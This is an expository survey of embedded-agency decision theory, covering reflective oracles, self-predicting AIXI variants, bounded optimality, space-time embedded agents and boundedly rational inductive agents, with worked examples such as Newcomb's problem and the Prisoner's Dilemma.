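Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of environments with a grain of truth. The class includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing other agents that reason about the same class. So an ideal Bayesian agent can have an accurate hypothesis about a world containing other agents like itself.

This doesn't ensure that the agent learns about the options it avoids. In one of their examples, two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing what game they are in. The one who wins when the coins match repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. She could win every round by always playing heads, and he could do so by playing the opposite of her pattern. But each starts out almost certain that any departure from its pattern would mean getting nothing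 ever again, so neither departs and neither learns that this belief is wrong.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Agents that do this come to play policies that are almost best responses to each other. This works because the agents explore, so the model hasn't replaced trials in the world. Even then, the agents typically don't learn to predict what would happen in situations their own play never brings about.

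*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) improves on these results and corrects part of the earlier treatment. It shows that ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it indefinitely approach an equilibrium without Thompson sampling. For players who don't know the game, the paper still uses Thompson sampling. The difference makes sense because players who know the game already know the payoffs for each combination of moves and only have to learn how the others behave.

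### Actions as evidence

When an agent's model of the world includes the agent, imagining an action can change what the agent believes about the rest of the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study how this affects an agent that makes several decisions in a row. They find two natural versions of evidential decision theory, one in which the agent treats only its next action as evidence and one in which it treats its entire future policy as evidence.

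In their example, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. An agent that might have the parasite can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. If the agent doesn't go, it may later meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. Petting the kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the illness, but it is a sign of having the parasite, so both evidential agents would refrain.

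An agent that treats only its next action as evidence pays for the doctor, because it hasn't met a kitten yet and still thinks it may well be infected. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence stays at home, because it notices that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one and concludes that it is probably healthy. Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and that 80 per cent of infected people would pet a kitten but only 20 per cent of healthy people would. Learning that someone wouldn't pet a kitten then lowers the chance that she is infected from 50 to 20 per cent. The second agent lowers its own estimate in this way just by planning, without any new information about its body.

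A causal agent ignores such evidence, so it sees the doctor and pets the kitten. But it does worse in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, because the closed box is already full or empty. In one variant, agents can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines them $2,000 if they take both boxes. The causal agent signs, takes only the closed box and ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent takes only the closed box even without the contract, so it gets the full million.

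Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. The researchers avoid the 0/0 problem only by assuming that the agent's model assigns every action a nonzero probability. They also admit that none of their agents fully models itself as part of the world. For example, an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself with the same source code is certain to face the same move it makes, but their causal graphs leave out this logical connection.

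### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own actions as inputs from outside. The most direct way to embed it is to have it predict its actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test its predictions in about the simplest environment possible, where each observation repeats the action the agent just took.

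Surprisingly, the predictor can fail to learn this. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably sure that the next observation will match. No computer program could generate such a sequence, but AIXI isn't computable either, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does.

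The failure occurs because the agent's actions come from a process that isn't among its hypotheses. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids this because its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. A chess player does something similar when she picks the move that leads to positions she usually wins, without working out how she would win them. Self-AIXI needs a grain of truth about itself, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to provide it.

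*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents the most ambitious of these frameworks. Its agents have beliefs about entire "universes", each of which describes how both the environment and the agent behave. They predict their own actions along with their observations, and use these predictions to plan. Simpler universes get more weight, as in AIXI.

As a result, such agents expect to meet others like themselves. If describing an agent's program takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes 200 bits, but describing two copies takes little more than 100. A universe with two copies can therefore get nearly 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a similar universe with two unrelated agents.

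This changes how the agents behave in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability s, it expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from betraying. It cooperates if s is above 75 per cent, so it cooperates with an exact copy, for which s is 100 per cent.

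The main result is that these agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how much the others resemble it. This result assumes that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The paper satisfies that assumption by constructing an alternative to reflective oracles, a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Under further conditions, the agents also approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

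These agents are still idealised. They consider every computable universe, which no real computer could do, and the convergence results concern the long run. The word "subjective" also matters, because a policy can be best according to an agent's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong about options the agent never takes.

An agent can make such errors if it treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it gives 90 per cent probability to being in universe A, where the right-hand path pays 10 and the agent goes right once in a thousand trips. It gives 10 per cent to universe B, where the right-hand path pays 1 and the agent goes right half the time. The left-hand path pays 5 in both. If the agent imagines going right, it becomes 98 per cent sure that it is in B, so it values the right-hand path at about 1.2 and goes left. Without this inference, it would value the right-hand path at 9.1 and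 go right.

In this case the agent corrects itself. Each trip to the left adds to the evidence for A, and by the seventh trip the right-hand path looks worth 5.8, so the agent tries it. But this correction depends on A and B predicting different usual behaviour for the agent. In the cosmic-ray example, going right is a sign that the agent was damaged that day, and earlier trips to the left can't make that less likely. The agent in that example avoids a better path because of the same reasoning that leads an agent to cooperate with its copy.

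### Simulating oneself as someone else

People don't seem to need any of this machinery to imagine actions they won't take. A cook is nearly certain that she won't put her hand on a hot stove, but she knows what would happen if she did, and that is why she is careful. She doesn't first ask what could have made her touch it, because what she knows about hot stoves applies to anybody's hand.

This suggests that an agent could simulate itself using the same methods it uses to predict other people. People do something like this when they plan ahead. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the bedroom is treating her sleepy self the next morning as another person, who has different priorities and tends to switch off alarms. An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill could likewise ask what a person gets by taking the $10, and set aside what it has proved about its own choice.

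The idea is promising but still only a sketch. If the agent knows the other person's program, it faces the same problem as before. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent evaluates the options of someone else's program, which always outputs Low, and still reaches an absurd conclusion about what would happen if the program output Med. So the agent also has to ignore part of what it knows about the other person, and the proposal doesn't specify which part.

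It also doesn't explain how an agent should decide what counts as external. Demski and Garrabrant observe that decision problems look easy from outside because whoever describes them has already done the hard part, dividing the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world doesn't observe where that division should go, particularly if the world contains copies of the agent.

The agent also has to decide what the people around it know about this imagined person. If the applicant for the security job imagines a stranger in her place who steals, the result of the simulation depends on whether he steals once on a whim or by habit. To learn from it, she has to know which stranger resembles her, and that depends on the decision she is trying to make.

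## What can a theory ask of an agent that cannot sample freely?

The job applicant can't tell which imagined stranger resembles her, so she can't work out what each of her options is worth. A theory of choice may not need those values. It could judge the whole program behind an agent's decisions by how well things go when a machine runs it, or judge pieces of advice by whether the agent gets the promised reward when it follows them.

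### Judging the program

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would always find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argue that theories of rational choice have been used to evaluate moves when they should be used to evaluate programs, because the designer of a chess computer chooses a program, and the program produces the moves.

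Their alternative is bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and set of environments if no other program that the machine can run does better there. In symbols, the best program is

arg max V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the average utility of everything that happens when M runs l in the environments E.

Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many. Eight megabytes can hold any of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which. The score includes games lost on time, so the program that searches to the end of the game does badly.

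Suppose an agent has three procedures for reaching a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their decisions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the agent knows it has eight seconds, it should run the slowest one. Now suppose it may have to act at any moment in the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely. The slowest procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

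Russell and Subramanian tried this on a simulated machine that reads postcodes and has to finish each letter before the next one arrives. At the most productive speed, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

Strict optimality is hard to prove for anything more complicated, so they also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, in complex enough environments, it would match every rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. To match a program built for a five-second deadline, it has to finish the one built for eight. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, so a machine four times as fast is enough.

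Comparing programs avoids several of the earlier problems. As in Halpern and Pass's approach, the program doesn't have to justify each decision about how long to think. In the five-and-ten problem, the designer compares a program that takes the $5 with one that takes the $10. These are different programs, so nobody has to imagine a program giving an output that its own code rules out.

The pi bet is harder because the verdict depends on the set E. As with MacFie's proposal, somebody has to choose a class of problems and know how well each program does on it.

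### An agent that its world computes

In bounded optimality, the machine is still separate from the environment, which can't damage it, slow it down or rewrite its memory. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove this separation in two steps. First they let the environment read and change the agent's code and memory, while a separate device still does the agent's computing. Then they remove the device, and the environment computes the agent too. The agent gets as much computation as its world provides, and the only limit set in advance is the length of its initial program.

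The value of a history h is then

V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γ · u(hs) + V(hs)].

Here s is a possible next state of the part of the world that started out as the agent, ρ gives the probability of that state, u is the utility of the history once s has happened, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value. The formula has no term for actions because everything the program does once it is in place is part of what the world does next.

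One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and some pattern inside the block is its "heart". Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and may destroy the heart. If utility is 1 for every step the heart survives, the best agent is the starting block whose heart lasts longest on average. Such a block might have to detect gliders and move out of their way, although no cells are marked as its sensors or controls.

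An embedded agent changes its world by calculating the consequences of its actions, so it seems to need a theory of self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid the issue by selecting the agent with the highest value, which will deal with self-reference as far as is useful in its world.

Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines an agent's intelligence in terms of a kind of super-intelligent designer, who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Embedded agents can't step outside the universe to think about how to think. The designer also has to sample freely, considering every possible program and knowing, without having to work it out, what each would achieve. The definition therefore again requires a table of option values, with programs in place of actions.

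Orseau and Ring's paper offers a partial reply. They write that "genuine choice" belongs only to the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so on this view nobody is outside the world.

But the programmers are then embedded agents, and their choice needs explaining too. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the designer of a bounded-optimal agent may run into the paradoxes of self-reference. Suppose a rival predicts which of two programs a designer will install. The cautious program earns ½, and the bold one earns 1 if the rival predicted the cautious one and 0 otherwise. If the rival is always right, a designer who tries to list each program's value and install the better one is in the same position as an agent facing the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

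The approach is easier to defend as a standard applied by someone other than the agent. Russell and Subramanian found the best programs for some simple machines, and an engineer who improves a mail sorter doesn't need a theory of how she herself fits into the world. They also show how to learn good procedures from experience, though they note that in their work the learning happens outside the agent. An agent that has to improve itself needs a different kind of standard.

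### Advice that comes with a promise

Oesterheld and colleagues propose such a standard for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one and estimates its reward, then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1.

In this theory, the agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. Two examples are "take the sure 0.6 and expect 0.6" and "take the digit of pi and expect 0.9". The set usually includes every program that runs within some time limit. A hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world, so an agent much smaller than its world can still consider many of them.

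An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards. If eₜ is the reward it estimates in round t and rₜ is the reward it receives, then the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must not stay above zero in the long run.

The second condition is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the reward it promises exceeds the agent's own estimate. The agent may reject any hypothesis finitely many times without justification. If it rejects one infinitely often, it must also test that hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over these tests, where rₜ is the reward received and hₜ is the reward promised. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must tend to negative infinity.

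Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. Together, the conditions require the agent to raise its estimate until it matches every promise it can't discredit, and then to earn as much as it estimated.

For example, suppose each round offers a choice between a new remote digit of pi and a sure 0.6. A hypothesis that predicts 0.6 from the sure option is always correct, so its record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or above, and its average reward must reach that level too. If the agent can't predict the digits, choosing the digit yields only 0.5 on average, so the agent has to take the sure option in almost every round.

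If the sure option pays 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 beats its promise by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of any promise below 0.5. The agent therefore has to learn to gamble. It makes the right choice in both cases without assigning a probability to any digit.

### An auction for the next decision

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account, and its balance is called its wealth. In every round:

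1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Take the bet on digits of pi, and suppose that one hypothesis promises 0.9 for the digit and has built up a wealth of 2. Another promises 0.6 for the sure option and has a wealth of 1. Ignoring allowances, the first four rounds might go like this:

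| Round | Bid for the digit | Bid for the sure option | Agent's reward | Wealth of the digit hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The digit hypothesis pays 0.9 for each test and gets back 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.4 each time. After the third round it can't afford to outbid the other hypothesis, and a run of lucky digits would only have delayed this. The other hypothesis pays 0.6 and gets back 0.6, so its wealth doesn't change.

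The allowances ensure that bad luck doesn't permanently exclude a good hypothesis. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total over time, but the average amount given out per round must approach zero. One suitable rule gives the i-th hypothesis 1/(n · i²) in round n.

Both conditions follow from the accounts. Once a hypothesis's wealth has been above zero, it never falls below zero again, so the winners can't overpay by more than the total of all allowances, which averages out to almost nothing per round over many rounds. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid and still doesn't win must be short of money. Since its allowances add up without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in its tests.

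The auction overcomes the first of Garrabrant's obstacles, in which a rich trader's bets kept an agent from ever taking the $10 bill. A hypothesis can't win by predicting a low reward for another option, because it can bid only on the option it recommends. If $10 counts as a reward of 1, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" needs to save only slightly more than 0.5 to outbid "take the $5 and expect 0.5". It then wins, receives 1, and has enough to win every later round.

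How soon this happens depends on the allowances. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list could predict the digits of pi. Under the rule above, the hypothesis would need about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds to save the 0.6 required to outbid the sure option. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²), it would need about 950. But larger allowances also make more bad tests possible. After 950 rounds, the agent's estimates could exceed its rewards by about 0.10 per round with the larger allowances, compared with about 0.01 under the first rule.

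### Why the promises matter

A simpler scheme would drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis has yielded the most reward when tested. This resembles what psychologists call the law of effect, under which an animal repeats responses that have led to satisfaction. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the simpler scheme isn't enough here.

Suppose the agent chooses between two numbers each round and receives the one it picks. The choices are 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number, and another recommends the smaller one in even rounds. If the agent tests the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, it earns 0.4 per test from the first and 0.6 from the second, so the second looks better even though its advice is worse.

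With promises, the agent judges each hypothesis by what it promised for that particular round. The first hypothesis promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, keeps both promises, and outbids the second whenever the two disagree. Testing at random would also remove the bias, as random assignment does in medical trials, but the agent would need a source of randomness that its environment can't predict.

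### The adversarial offer again

The auction also works in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where an agent that tries to know the value of both options contradicts itself. The auction requires only the reward for the option the agent takes, which is always ½ for the sure option and 0 for the other.

The hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises ½ never loses money. One that recommends the other option and promises 1 loses its entire bid whenever it wins. If it is first on the list and receives 1/n in round n, it has to accumulate more than ½ before it can win again, which takes longer each time. Between the thousandth and millionth rounds it wins only about 14 times, and the agent loses about 7 units of reward to those tests, out of nearly 500,000. The share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option therefore approaches 100 per cent, and its estimates approach ½, the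 reward it gets.

A BRIA can run the auction without any randomness, and its opponent may know its program and predict every choice.

### Living with regret

Oesterheld and colleagues' setting resembles a bandit problem in which a player can get advice from a panel of experts. The usual aim in such problems is to minimise regret, which is how much more reward the player would have received by following the best single expert. Calculating regret requires knowing the rewards of the untaken options, which BRIA theory leaves undefined by design.

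The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows why regret is a poor guide. An agent that takes the guaranteed ½ every round earns the most it can, but its regret is ½ per round, because an expert recommending the other option would supposedly have earned 1. A deterministic agent could reduce its regret to ¼ by taking the other option half the time, but it would then earn only ¼ per round.

If the agent can randomise independently of its environment, it can bring its regret per round down to zero in the long run. But Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which doing so would be a mistake. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A is worth ¼ + p/2, and option B is always worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since B was worth 1. An agent that always takes B earns 0.25 and has no regret, because A was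 also worth 0.25. The agent that minimises regret therefore earns two-thirds less, and its regret is lower only because the option it didn't take was worth less.

They accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice. To predict one, an opponent might need to know the exact state of its machine and everything its camera has recorded. But they find it odd for a theory of rational choice to depend on the ability to randomise, since an agent could be in a situation where random numbers aren't available.

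### What a BRIA can count on

Oesterheld and colleagues prove three main results about the rewards of these agents.

The first concerns guaranteed payoffs. If every round includes an option that pays at least some amount whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The proof is the argument about the sure 0.6, since a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises the guaranteed amount never promises more than the option pays. It follows that nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can always walk away.

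A BRIA also learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is reliable, following the advice "take the closed box and expect a million" yields a million every time. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice, but a BRIA reaches it without using conditional probabilities, so it never has to divide by zero.

The theorem applies only if the option yields the guaranteed reward every time the agent takes it. This condition holds if the interviewer can foresee each individual theft, because honesty then always gets the applicant the job. But an interviewer who judges people by their habits may reject an applicant who has recently been stealing, even on a day when she would have been honest, so the theorem does not apply to her.

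The second result covers payoffs that merely look random. Suppose no program within a certain time limit can pick out a set of rounds in which an option's average payoff differs from its overall average. A BRIA that runs within the same limit will then earn at least that overall average in the long run. Remote digits of pi seem to be payoffs of this kind.

The third result is about two BRIAs that play the same game against each other every round. Each is sure of at least the amount it could secure against the worst possible response from its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, that amount is 1, which is what each player gets when both betray. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some BRIAs settle arbitrarily close to it. BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues note that agents that minimise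 regret end up betraying each other.

The proof shows how cooperation can last. Suppose both players cooperate in 95 per cent of rounds and estimate a reward of 1.8. Their average reward is at least 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so they don't overestimate. In the remaining rounds, one player tests hypotheses that predict more than 1.8, such as "betray and expect 3", while the other betrays. The tester then gets at most 1, so each test lowers the hypothesis's record by at least 0.8. Both players have good grounds for rejecting betrayal, because they tested it only in rounds when the other player also betrayed.

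This is a weakness as well as a strength. In the proof, the tests coincide with the punishments by design, but nothing in the theory makes two separately built agents follow that pattern. They might equally well betray each other in 90 per cent of rounds and earn 1.1 each.

### The price of testing everything

A BRIA always needs more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could run the agent's program to find out which option it was about to take, then recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis but could never test it, because it would never take the recommended option. The extra computing power can be small. If the hypotheses take about t² steps in round t, the agent can use t² times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Because of this gap, the hypotheses can't reliably predict the agent's choices.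 The chicken rule had to create a similar ignorance by making the agent take any action it proves it won't take.

The agent aims only at the reward for the current round. Suppose one option pays 0.6 every day, while another pays 0.7 today but reduces every later reward to 0.1. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 0.7 is right about today's reward, so the agent has no reason to reject it. Testing also doesn't protect the agent from traps like the one in Hutter's example, because the agent must test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. Extending the theory to long-term plans is a much harder problem.

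The two conditions also concern only the long run, so an agent that chooses absurdly for a million rounds and behaves well afterwards is still a BRIA. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody could do much better in general. In their view, no theory can specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They leave open whether one could make a BRIA's estimates fit together the way a logical inductor's prices do.

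Goldbach's conjecture raises a further difficulty, because if it is true, checking even numbers one by one will never settle it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a finite calculation can answer every logical question in Oesterheld's examples, since the agent has to receive its reward at a fixed time. For other questions, one might try paying out each day according to the evidence so far. Take the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number. If only numbers up to 100 are considered on day 100, then 100 passes the test, and 101 passes on day 101 in the same way, so the restricted claim is true every day although the full claim is false.

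### One decision

The requirement of a long series of decisions is the most serious limitation for the pi bettor, because she has only one bet to make and BRIA theory places no condition on any single choice.

Demski thinks this is unavoidable. In his view, an agent that isn't logically omniscient can't be expected to get any particular decision right, by almost any definition of "right". It may not have worked out the relevant facts, and even if it has, it may not yet have learned how to respond to them. We can expect at most that it generally improves over time, provided nothing kills it first. A theory of rationality for such agents should therefore describe how they change.

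One objection is that people understood what cats want, and how they try to get it, long before anyone knew about evolution. A cat lives for a limited time, learns a limited amount and never approaches perfect behaviour, yet it clearly pursues goals. It would be strange if a theory of agents could describe the process that produced cats but not a cat stalking a bird. It may also be easier to work out what makes a single decision good before studying the processes that produce agents capable of making it.

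Demski agrees that questions about single decisions are often easier to study, but he doubts that any agent is good at making such decisions without some history of learning. The pi bettor has such a history, since she has met other calculations she couldn't finish and other odds she couldn't beat, and she can ask how well her way of handling them has worked. She still has to judge for herself whether this bet belongs with those earlier ones.
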